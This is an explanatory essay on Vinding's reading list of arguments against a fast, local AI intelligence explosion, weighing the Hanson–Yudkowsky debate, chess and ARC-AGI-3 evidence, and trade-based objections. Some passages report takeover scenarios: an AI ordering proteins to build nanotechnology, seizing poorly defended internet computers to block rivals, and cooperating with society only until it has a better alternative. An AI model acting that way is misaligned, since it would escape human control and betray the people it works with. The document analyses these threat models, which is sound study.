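# Magnus Vinding's "A Contra AI FOOM Reading List" and the case against a local intelligence explosion

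## What the reading list contains and what it argues against

*A Contra AI FOOM Reading List* is a web page on which the writer Magnus Vinding collects essays, talks and books that cast doubt on forecasts of FOOM, or a hard takeoff. In such a forecast, a machine of roughly human ability starts to improve its own design, each improvement helps with the next, and within weeks or less that one machine outgrows the rest of the world. Vinding published the list in December 2017 and last updated it in November 2023. It has 99 entries, 39 of them credited to the economist Robin Hanson, and five further books that Vinding considers relevant background, among them *The Secret of Our Success* and *The Knowledge Illusion*.

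According to his *About* page, Vinding has a mathematics degree from the University of Copenhagen, co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering in 2020, and left it in 2026 to do independent research. He made the list because he thought the literature was lopsided. People who expected a hard takeoff had written whole books about it, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. People who doubted it tended to think other things mattered more, so they wrote their books about those and gave the takeoff question only an essay or a few blog posts. Vinding worried that people who read only the books would see one side and might overlook more important problems. Whether the sceptics were right depends on what exactly they were denying.

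### From Good's argument to FOOM

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965, in a passage that appears in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. It has three steps:

1. Imagine an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
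3. The ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

Most of the later dispute is about what Good's passage leaves out. It doesn't say how quickly machines would improve or by how much. A machine that can design a better successor might need an hour or ten years to do it, and the successor might be ten times better or barely better. Even endless improvement might not add up to much. If the first redesign adds half of the machine's original ability, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on forever, the machine's ability only doubles. Good also didn't specify who would own the machines. One laboratory might own them all, or thousands of firms might each own a few and buy improvements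 from one another.

Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over them in late 2008, in a long exchange of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman. They debated again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is an e-book that collects the posts, a transcript of the live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published it. "Foom" is shorthand for a hard-takeoff intelligence explosion. It is not an acronym, as a contributor to LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* explained in 2011. The argument continued after the book, and the LessWrong Wiki lists a 2014 post in which Hanson responded to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2017 exchange about AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays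 the board game Go.

Yudkowsky's contribution to the theory was a detailed account of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which a system's gains in ability help it to make further gains. In a post of 1 December 2008, he gave the example of an AI that can write software. If someone asks it for a chess program, it writes one, much as a human programmer would. If someone asks it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, it can also install the new algorithm in itself, because its own memory runs on one, and start the next task with a better memory. Yudkowsky compared this with using the interest on a bond to buy more bonds, which produces compound growth, instead of spending it.

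Yudkowsky wanted the term kept narrow. Many people told him that humanity was already improving itself and undergoing an intelligence explosion. He answered that farming can feed more inventors and science can give them better methods of discovery, but neither rewires the brain, whereas an AI that rewrites its own source code changes the thing that does the thinking. He expected a sharp change in behaviour, which he illustrated with nuclear fission. If each neutron in a pile sets off 0.9994 further neutrons, the reaction shrinks to a quarter of one percent of its starting amount over ten thousand rounds. If each sets off 1.0006, it grows to about four hundred times the starting amount. According to the summary accompanying LessWrong's rerun of *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process turned on itself will either flatline or go FOOM, and will almost certainly not progress at a human pace.

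### Speed and locality

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, distinguishes takeoff speed from "timelines", which are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Someone can expect human-level AI next year followed by a slow takeoff, or human-level AI in a century followed by a takeoff that lasts a weekend.

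Yudkowsky claimed that AI development would probably include "a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. The increase would leave one AI far smarter than anything else around and able to quickly produce technologies that would take humans decades. These would probably include molecular nanotechnology, which the AI might get by ordering custom proteins over the internet with a 72-hour turnaround.

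"Local" refers to where the increase happens. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the standard story, in which a single AI system and a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in AI software architecture and apply it to their own system. In a local takeoff, that one project outgrows the rest of the world, whereas in a distributed takeoff many systems, firms and countries advance together, trading with and copying one another. FOOM requires both speed and locality, but some writers use "hard takeoff" for speed alone, which causes much confusion.

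In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that most critics of his FOOM scenario rejected "fast", while Hanson rejected "local". Of the two, "local" matters more to Yudkowsky's case. When Hanson described the scenario as some sixty doublings of capability in about a week, Yudkowsky answered that a week sounded wrong for growth on that scale, except perhaps at the very end. He pictured some years of work to reach a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude on the way to nanotechnology, and more after that. The next day he added that his argument would still hold if the FOOM took two years. Part of his reasoning was that human units of time are a poor measure for computers. A processor running at two billion cycles a second performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> steps in a week and 10<sup>19</sup> in a century, a range he regarded as narrow. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one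 year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that the FOOM would still be local, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of.

Hanson also expects enormous change. In *AI Risk, Again*, an entry on the list, he projects from past trends that the world economy will enter a transition of roughly a decade at some time in the next few centuries. Afterward, output may double every few months or faster, instead of every fifteen years as it does now. If it doubled every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in a year. That is fast by any historical standard, and on the two axes Hanson's view is fast and distributed. Scott Alexander calls Hanson's position gradual in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which is also fair if the comparison is with Yudkowsky's timescale of weeks or hours.

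Vinding is further from Yudkowsky than Hanson is. Docker (2021) used the title of a podcast interview, *Magnus Vinding on reducing suffering*, to sum up Vinding's view that AI progress is likely to be "gradual and distributed". None of the three defends a gradual but local takeoff, in which one project pulls slowly ahead over many years, although a two-year FOOM is a step in that direction.

Speed and locality are separate ideas, but rapid progress can make an intelligence explosion local by turning a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as the rival; if it doubles every month, the leader is sixty-four times as capable. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading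 system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. A sceptic who accepts very rapid progress therefore needs a reason to think rivals would keep up.

### What the entries deny

Vinding grouped the entries by author, which makes it hard to see how much the authors disagree with each other. If the entries are sorted by the claim they deny, the largest group denies that an intelligence explosion would be local. Hanson's "I Still Don't Get Foom" is typical, and Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* describes an alternative in which general ability comes from a large collection of AI services. Hanson and Drexler account for 41 of the 99 entries, although a few of Hanson's pieces, such as "This AI Boom Will Also Bust", concern the pace of AI progress in general.

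Hanson's share is less varied than the number 39 suggests, because it is one economist's long-running case, restated as the field changed. One of his entries is the debate e-book, and nine others, including "AI Go Foom" and "What Core Argument?", are chapters of it. Other entries return to the same dispute later. "The Betterness Explosion" dates from 2011 and "Foom Update" from 2022, according to the episode notes for Hanson and Hanania's *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, which is also on the list.

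Other authors deny that there would be an explosion at all, regardless of who owned the machines. Examples include Ramez Naam's "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye", Theodore Modis's "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", the philosopher David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis" and Vinding's own "Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion". A growth explosion is a rise in economic growth so large that world output doubles in a year or less. Hanson, the list's most frequent author, projects such an explosion, so on this question he agrees with Yudkowsky and disagrees with Vinding.

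Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that AI will transform the world and disputes only that the change will be abrupt. Yudkowsky and Christiano later discussed his essay "Takeoff speeds" line by line, and its first heading there is "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Christiano means that in a slow takeoff, systems short of superintelligence will already have sped up the economy before the most powerful ones arrive. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, though most people would call even that an explosion. The essay is on a list of FOOM sceptics because FOOM requires a sudden jump from a fairly normal world, and Christiano does not expect the world to be normal by then.

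A few works on the list argue that self-improvement is already under way, including Tim Tyler's "The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now" and Jacob Buckman's "Recursively Self-Improving AI Is Already Here", though their titles could be mistaken for support for FOOM. If self-improvement has been going on for years without a FOOM, then self-improvement alone is not enough to cause one. This argument greatly irritated Yudkowsky in 2008, and his case against it depends heavily on his claim that rewriting one's own thinking machinery is a different process from ordinary technical progress.

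Finally, some entries are about whether AI is dangerous. The psychologist Steven Pinker's "We're told to fear robots. But why do we think they'll turn on us?" is mainly about what machines would want, and Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" is about the argument that AI threatens human survival. Whether AI is dangerous is a separate question from whether a FOOM will happen, since a FOOM could produce a benevolent machine and a slow, distributed takeoff could still end badly for people. Vinding does not treat AI as harmless and, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, sees a "massive moral urgency" in avoiding horrific AI-controlled outcomes and a roughly equal urgency in avoiding horrific human-controlled ones. The two questions are easy to confuse. In July 2022 an editor added Vinding's list to the further reading for the EA Forum Wiki (2020) entry on AI risk scepticism, which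 the wiki defines as doubt that advanced AI poses a catastrophic or existential risk.

### The list as a source

Vinding notes that he does not necessarily agree with everything in the entries, though he thinks each makes at least some good points. He writes that Pinker has made bad arguments that make scepticism about FOOM "seem ignorant". He also warns that some of the listed authors do not consider a hard takeoff extremely unlikely and only think other scenarios are more likely. This last warning matters most for anyone citing the list as a count of sceptics, because it could include both an author who gives FOOM a one-in-five chance and one who thinks it impossible.

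The list is deliberately one-sided, and Vinding meant it to be read alongside Bostrom and Barrat. It rarely shows how a believer in FOOM would answer the entries. The main exception is the debate e-book, where Yudkowsky has as much room as Hanson. Some entries are also forecasts about dates, such as Scott Aaronson's "The Singularity Is Far" and Paul Allen's "The Singularity Isn't Near". These go out of date faster than arguments about how a takeoff would unfold, and FOOM would be no more likely if they turned out to be wrong.

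The larger limitation is that the list stops in November 2023. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a period of scepticism about short timelines in 2025, after which many experts in early 2026 suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. Two prominent works of 2025 repeat the imbalance that Vinding complained about, with a book on one side and an essay on the other. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. In the essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its economic effects to take decades, because organisations adopt new methods much more slowly than researchers invent them.

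## Whether intelligence belongs to single minds or to shared tools

Vinding's own case against FOOM starts from the meaning of "intelligence". He made it in *Reflections on Intelligence*, a book of 2016 that he later revised. Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017), reviewed the book and found it the most eloquent and compelling version so far of an argument that Hanson and the writer J Storrs Hall had made earlier. Its premises and conclusion are:

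1. Intelligence, in the sense that matters, is the ability to achieve goals.
2. That ability comes from tools, which may be cognitive, physical, cultural or societal.
3. Most of these tools lie outside any one mind.
4. A better mind therefore gains little on its own.

The first premise follows a common definition of intelligence. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected 70 definitions and concluded that most came down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. In the second, Vinding uses "tool" very broadly, to include vocal cords, hammers, the brain's machinery for recognising faces, the language a child picks up from its parents, and an economy in which people can buy laptops that none of them could build alone. For the third, he compares a tribe of thirty humans with a tribe of thirty chimpanzees and notes that neither rules the Earth. He argues that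 humans pulled ahead because millions of them could accumulate information and cooperate in using it.

### Two meanings of intelligence

Vinding later labelled two meanings of "intelligence". Intelligence 1 is individual cognitive ability, roughly what IQ tests are meant to measure. Intelligence 2 is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A Moon landing requires a great deal of Intelligence 1, but also factories, fuel and launch pads.

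In a long critique of an essay by Lukas Gloor, who urges altruists to prioritise AI, Vinding complains that writers shift from one meaning of intelligence to the other. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, point to a machine with growing cognitive ability, and conclude that all its abilities must be growing. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, he argues, cars would drive no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. People could improve their machines, but Vinding puts the efficiency of most machines at 15 to 40 percent of the physical maximum, so it could double fewer than three times. People could also build more machines, but only as fast as existing machines and energy supplies allowed.

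The two meanings do differ, but that alone doesn't show that a better mind gains little. A pilot is a small part of an airliner and cannot fly without the rest of it, yet replacing a bad pilot with a good one makes a large difference. Vinding also has to show that a better mind could not quickly get the tools it lacks. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI has no laboratory, so it orders proteins online from companies that have one. In a modern economy, anyone who can pay can buy or rent most tools, so Intelligence 1 can achieve more than it did among isolated hunter-gatherers.

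In a published conversation, Gloor and Tobias Baumann discussed a version of this objection, that tools amplify the advantage of whoever is more intelligent than the competition, so a quick AI takeover becomes more likely as technology advances. Vinding replied in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017) that in a more advanced society the competition is also more capable, the AI has more technology to master, and people know more about the risks. He also denied thinking that IQ differences are unimportant. In his view, nearly everything people do requires the brain, but almost all of it requires other things as well.

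Vinding went further and rejected the contrast between intelligence and tools, because he thinks cognitive abilities are themselves tools. "I think it's tools all the way down," he wrote. This weakens his case against FOOM somewhat. If cognitive skills are tools, a system's abilities depend on how many tools it can hold or command, and a computer program can hold far more of the cognitive and cultural ones than a human can.

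### Tools that build tools

Another chapter of *Reflections on Intelligence* describes how people use an enormous collection of existing tools to make new ones, which then join the collection. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from the next chapter, Vinding applies this to Good's argument. Computers already perform calculations that no human could, and engineers in almost every field depend on them to design the next generation of technology. Superhuman abilities therefore already help to build superhuman abilities, and the result has been continued growth rather than an abrupt explosion.

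The software engineer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes at length, gave the example of the chip maker Intel in 2010. Intel's engineers design processors on computers. Better processors let them run more detailed simulations and hand more of the work to design software, which helps them design still better processors. Naam counts the whole company, people and machines together, as a self-improving superintelligence. Yet Intel's percentage growth slowed as it got larger, as did that of Google and most big technology companies. Naam concludes that self-improvement does not always lead to runaway growth, because negative feedback also slows growth. Vinding adds that even a giant company contributes only modestly to the world economy and depends on it completely.

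Company growth is a poor measure of the loop that Naam describes, because a chip maker's sales can slow as it runs out of new customers, even while its chips improve as fast as ever. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky had already questioned whether the loop was strong enough to matter. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, chips would take perhaps nineteen months to double in power instead of eighteen, and that with computers from ten years in the future, they would take perhaps seventeen. If so, computing power was not what held the engineers back, and better chips did little to speed up the development of the next ones.

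He then supposed that the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months, the third four and a half, and so on. If *t* is calendar time, *y* is the time that the engineers experience, and chip speed grows as *e<sup>y</sup>*, then

*dy/dt = e<sup>y</sup>*, which gives *y = −ln(C − t)*,

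where *C* is a constant. As *t* approaches *C*, *y* goes to infinity. In the simpler version with whole doublings, the intervals add up to 36 months. Physical limits would stop the process before then, and Yudkowsky did not think the scenario realistic. He wanted to separate engineers who use computers from engineers who run on them.

Yudkowsky admitted having no inside knowledge of Intel. When a commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, Yudkowsky answered that a cluster of old machines would do. Hanson objected that the model left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. Yudkowsky's post also allows that sensors and manipulators could be the limiting resource, in which case progress would depend on how fast they improve. Naam's example is therefore good evidence that not every feedback loop explodes, but much weaker evidence about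 a loop in which machines do most of the research.

### The chimpanzee analogy

Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) calls an analogy often used to argue for FOOM deceptive. The analogy is that humans are somewhat smarter than chimpanzees and dominate them completely, so a machine somewhat smarter than humans might dominate humans. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and can beat them at some video games. Humans are better at learning language, learning from others and cooperating, and these traits led to two large differences between what humans and chimpanzees can do.

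Vinding describes symbolic language and cumulative technology as steps from zero to one. Symbolic language lets people represent and develop complex ideas, and only humans keep building on the inventions of their ancestors. Physicists went from having no theory of planetary motion to predicting it very accurately, so a future intelligence can only make the predictions slightly better. Biologists could discover evolution by natural selection only once. Humans also went from harvesting no energy, other than by digesting food, to harvesting hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, and any further increase is a matter of quantity.

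Vinding points out that these differences mostly arose between early humans and modern ones, long after the human and chimpanzee lines had split. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as modern ones, but no culture existed to teach it to them. He concludes that people who credit the whole difference to better brains will expect too much from a better "brain" in a machine.

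*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives some support to this. The original post argues that chimpanzees are clever but leopards still kill them, so greater intelligence does not reliably bring dominance, and something more specific must have happened with humans. One commenter draws on Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, which is also on Vinding's list. Henrich describes European explorers who died in places where local people lived well, and isolated populations that lost the ability to make complex technology, such as boats, when they became too small.

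A different first step may still be possible, even though humanity can't repeat its own. The post's author considers it an open question whether a new divide will separate AI from humans, and commenters suggested several candidates. A human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, and much of the expertise dies with the person, whereas an AI might copy itself in seconds or minutes. It could also be an expert in every field at once and notice connections that take decades to spread among human specialists.

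The history of culture also gives limited guidance about speed. Humans needed many thousands of years to accumulate their knowledge because they had to discover it, whereas an AI can begin with the results. To illustrate this, the commenter who cited Henrich imagined someone with modern computing power and code in 1950, who might not have got a language model to do very much because there was no internet to train it on. This supports Vinding's claim that ability depends on culture, but it also gives a reason why a machine might acquire in months what took people millennia.

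### Chess and the width of the human range

Vinding's essay also criticises a popular picture of intelligence as a single scale. In the version he describes, Einstein scores 100, an average person 98, a village idiot 90, a chimpanzee 60 and a rat 30. Future AI might score many hundreds of points higher than any of them. On such a scale, a machine that reached the village idiot's score would pass Einstein's almost immediately.

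Vinding tests the picture on chess, where Elo ratings predict results between players. An early beginner has a rating of about 300. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the highest that any human has reached, and Vinding cites estimates of about 3600 for the best possible machine. If one player is rated *D* points below another, the weaker player's expected score per game is

*E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>D/400</sup>)*,

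where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. For a gap of 700 points, this gives 1.75 percent, or three or four draws in a hundred games and no wins. Applied to Vinding's figures, the formula gives:

| Weaker and stronger player | Gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner (300) and Carlsen (2882) | 2,582 | About one point in 2.9 million games |
| Expert (2100) and Carlsen (2882) | 782 | 1.1 percent |
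| Carlsen (2882) and best possible machine (3600) | 718 | 1.6 percent |

The gap between a beginner and Carlsen is more than three times the gap between Carlsen and the estimated ceiling, the opposite of what the popular scale implies.

The supposed ceiling is probably too low, since existing software has reached it. By 2025 the computer chess rating list CCRL rated the program Stockfish slightly above 3600, although such lists rate programs mainly against other programs, so their numbers don't match human ratings exactly.

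Draws also hold ratings down at the top. When DeepMind's AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64 percent corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points. Even a perfect player cannot be rated far above an opponent who nearly always draws. Science and engineering have no obvious equivalent of a draw. According to a post on the Princeton CITP blog, it is very plausible that the design of new machines will show diminishing returns like those in chess, though nobody can know for sure. Chess shows that the popular scale is wrong for at least one skill, and Vinding himself says that it does not represent the full picture.

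### From four decades to eight months

Vinding's other evidence for a wide human range is how long computers took to cross it. They could beat a chess novice in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, by which time computing power had grown a millionfold. A recent test gives a very different result.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules, and even the goal, by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans. In March 2026 the best AI models scored below 1 percent. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November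 its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 and 100 percent on the same two setups, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public. Of the ten who tried a game labelled ka59, three completed all seven levels and three completed none. The range of human ability at these games therefore looks wide, yet AI models went from almost nothing to better than a typical successful human in eight months.

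The eight months and the four decades are not strictly comparable, partly because the scores work differently. Elo ratings rise with each small improvement, from beginner level upwards. ARC-AGI-3 gives very little credit for inefficient play, and momom2, a LessWrong user, called the original scoring "close to a binary metric" of whether a model matched the best humans, so a model could have improved a lot while its score stayed near zero. The Decoder noted at launch that models also got no bonus for beating the human baseline. ARC Prize later compared models with the median player instead of the second-best and gave some credit for faster play, but these changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, far too little to explain the jump.

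The human standards also differ. Kasparov was the best chess player in the world, whereas a score of 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 means matching the median human who completed each level. GPT-6 Astra exceeded that standard, using fewer actions than the median on 96 percent of levels, but the test does not compare it with a world champion.

The starting points differ even more. Chess programmers in the 1950s had almost no computing power, while the models of March 2026 built on decades of hardware and software. Vinding made the same point about AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess with less than 24 hours of practice, but only after people had spent many years working on its algorithm and chips.

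The model also had some of the ability before the test could detect it. The adapted setup lets a model keep its private reasoning from one turn to the next and compress a long history instead of losing it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these changes tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but Sol completed all six with the new settings. This fits Vinding's view that ability depends on tools as well as on the mind that uses them. But it is awkward for his case against a local takeoff, because the extra tools were a few pieces of software that one company could supply.

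Even on the standard setup, a rise from under 1 percent to 70.3 percent in eight months is very fast. How long machines take to cross the human range depends more on the state of AI research than on how wide the range is. Vinding may well be right that the range is wide, but he can't infer from the history of chess that machines will cross it slowly in other fields.

### Unwritten knowledge

*Reflections on Intelligence* gives another reason why a machine could not quickly take over what an economy does. Vinding argues that most of what people do at work is not written down. His examples of this tacit knowledge range from turning the right knobs on an oil rig to reading faces. People can't deduce such skills from a few principles and have to learn them by trial and error, so an AI would have to work with the people who have them to expand the economy.

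Sotala called this argument compelling but thought that machine learning was already weakening it. Tacit knowledge is largely pattern recognition, which computers were getting good at. Vinding had given reading faces as an example, but computers already recognised faces better than humans did and were starting to match them at interpreting emotional expressions. A DeepMind system had improved power efficiency by 15 percent at Google data centres that engineers had already optimised heavily. Sotala also expected companies to install more sensors and reorganise their work around AI, until much of the old know-how became unnecessary. Software in Amazon's warehouses already arranged goods in an order that made little sense to humans and told workers where to go. Sotala considered it plausible that a community of AIs would break away together, but did not conclude that a single AI would.

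In a comment on the review, the AI researcher V. Kosoy disputed the other half of Vinding's argument, the advantage of society over any single mind. Kosoy argued that a society's abilities grow much more slowly than its population, because people communicate slowly and coordination takes effort. One AI might therefore surpass humanity as a whole, and it would start with all the knowledge that humanity has accumulated. Kosoy added that all of this was speculation, because nobody knows the laws by which intelligence scales.

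Language models have since borne out much of what Kosoy wrote about the starting point. In 2017 Sotala cited a rule of thumb that a program needed at least 10 million labelled examples to match humans at a task. Developers now train models on huge amounts of unlabelled text, and a single model absorbs more writing than any person could read. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. Written culture is still a shared tool, but a machine can absorb most of it and use it without help from the people who wrote it.

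Vinding's argument holds up better for knowledge that nobody has recorded. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote in spring 2026 that reasoning models could automate a field if they had enough knowledge of it and exact feedback on whether their answers were right. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. Work on an oil rig may meet neither until someone installs sensors, collects the data and finds a way to grade the results. The need for these steps would slow an AI down but not stop it permanently, and the delay would be longest in physical industries, which a FOOM would eventually need. Kosoy's point about recorded knowledge is also limited as an argument for a local takeoff, because much of that knowledge is available to every large AI developer and so can make a machine very capable without putting it ahead of its rivals.

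## Whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world

To outgrow the rest of the world, one project would have to improve faster than everyone else combined, including everyone who copies it.

In November 2008 Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's case that one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world, so that he could answer it. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint the summary as a chapter called "AI Go Foom", which is on Vinding's list even though it states the opposing view. Yudkowsky's argument, as Hanson summarised it, is that a machine can redesign itself far more thoroughly than people can, so its ability can grow faster than theirs. A system that grows faster would eventually overtake the others, however far behind it started.

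How soon it wins depends on the difference between two growth rates. Suppose a project starts with a fraction *f* of the rest of the world's capability. If the project doubles *p* times a week and the rest of the world doubles *w* times a week, the project catches up after

*log<sub>2</sub>(1/f) / (p − w)* weeks.

A project that starts at a millionth of the size of the rest of the world must double about 20 more times than the rest of the world to catch up. If it doubles every week while everyone else stands still, that takes 20 weeks. If others copy or buy enough of its improvements to double every two weeks, it takes 40. If they get all of its improvements, it never catches up. Most of Hanson's arguments are reasons to think that the world's growth rate, *w*, would stay close to the project's, *p*.

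### Many small improvements

Hanson's main reason for doubt is that ability consists of many separate pieces. In *Irreducible Detail*, he compares intelligence with code-breaking. No general method breaks every code, and code-breakers need to know many details about particular codes and their weaknesses. Brains and computer programs likewise handle each task with many modules, none of them fully general. Hanson thinks the overall design matters much less than having more and better modules. If so, no project can get far ahead by discovering one powerful theory of intelligence. He therefore considers it unrealistic to expect a single team to invent superintelligence.

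Hanson also appeals to the record of innovation. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, he says that most innovation consists of many small advances, with a few bigger ones once in a while. He adds that progress is not "lumpy" in any field when measured by how often researchers cite each paper. Citations are a weak test because they measure attention as well as importance. Even if large advances are rare, FOOM would need only one.

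Hanson began his debate with Yudkowsky by imagining a company called UberTool that improves its own tools, uses them to build better ones, and keeps the results secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could form a set of tools for improving one another. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the project, since good tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

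Hanson then listed what affects the gap between competitors. It widens when resources are unequal or designs depend on a few crucial choices, and narrows when information leaks or competitors share standards. Trade between competitors also narrows it, because a firm that supplies the winner shares in the winner's gains. He thought farming and industry had left the winners less far ahead than the origin of life had, mainly because information had become easier to copy.

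Yudkowsky accepted the factors and added more, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. He also pointed out that many people can use the same design at once, but an AI that seized poorly defended computers on the internet could keep other AIs from using them.

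### Trade and specialised services

Hall argues from trade that an AI would do badly by working only on itself. In February 2009, in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, he estimated that 30,000 people were working to improve AI and assumed that their models improved at the pace of Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. This works out to an improvement of about 60 percent a year for the whole field, or 0.002 percent for each researcher. A single human-level AI that spent all its time on self-improvement would therefore hardly improve. It would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year.

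Becoming good at making chips wouldn't help the AI either, because Intel would be getting better too. Hall says his conclusion holds even if a hundredth as many researchers could produce the same progress. The solitary AI would then improve by 0.2 percent a year, still far below 60 percent.

The argument works well for one AI of human ability. It is weaker for a project that can run many copies of such an AI, because on Hall's numbers 30,000 copies would equal the entire field. Hall answers that the rest of the world would be running copies too, so the field the project has to match would also grow. That is true if others can obtain a comparable system. The argument also shows only that an AI gains by buying from others, and a project could buy everything its rivals offer while keeping its own best improvements to itself.

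In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) divides the work further, among many AI services such as translation, engineering design and the development of new services. AI research would speed up as machines took over its tasks, but the improvement would be spread across many systems rather than occur inside one agent that rewrites itself. He thinks this automation is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, but he rejects the idea that a single machine would produce it.

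Hanson welcomed the idea in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) and connected it to what economists know about the size of firms. Firms tend to make whatever they must coordinate closely with their main decisions or cannot easily specify in a contract, and to buy the rest. He argues that this is why capitalism did not end in the few giant monopolies that Marx expected.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, whom Hanson quotes, objected that a system trained as a whole usually beats one that people assemble from parts, as had already happened in image recognition and language. Shah expected separate services to come first and unified agents to overtake them. Later developments favour Shah's view, since a single general model now translates, writes software and proves theorems, although it often calls on other programs to do so. This counts against Drexler's idea of narrow services, but much less against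 Hanson's claim about rivals, because several companies have such a model.

### A few large insights

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that a few innovations matter far more than the rest because they change the process that produces innovations. Natural selection is much simpler than a cat's body, yet changes to how selection works, such as sexual reproduction, began new eras in the history of life. Writing and science had a similar effect on human culture, and Yudkowsky expected an AI that redesigns itself to be a much larger change of the same kind.

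Hanson thought that history could test this. If Yudkowsky was right, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, but Hanson judged the three increases to be of similar size. He also thought that farming had led to writing, rather than the reverse, and that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Yudkowsky answered that he had not even thought of farming as a major innovation, because he was considering the power to design things rather than the size of the economy. With only three cases, and poor data on the first, neither man could prove much this way.

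He also denied that a self-improving AI would necessarily cooperate with a society whose goals differed from its own. In a comment on Sotala's review, Kosoy added that an AI might cooperate only until it had prepared a better alternative. Hall's argument gives the AI a reason to trade only as long as it benefits from trading.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended to Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality could be more extreme than his argument required. The progress also fits poorly with Hanson's expectation that broad ability would need thousands of good modules, because one training method produced much of it. But it does not support a local takeoff, because the gains came without any AI rewriting its own source code and depended on data and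 chips that rivals could also buy.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like the brain, thinks this reassurance applies only to the present kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that a fairly simple, undiscovered learning method would outclass language models, and that the human brain shows such a method can exist. It might need very little computing power. Byrnes guesses that once someone got it to do anything impressive, superintelligence might be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. A small team could do that research before anyone else took the approach seriously, and without recursive self-improvement.

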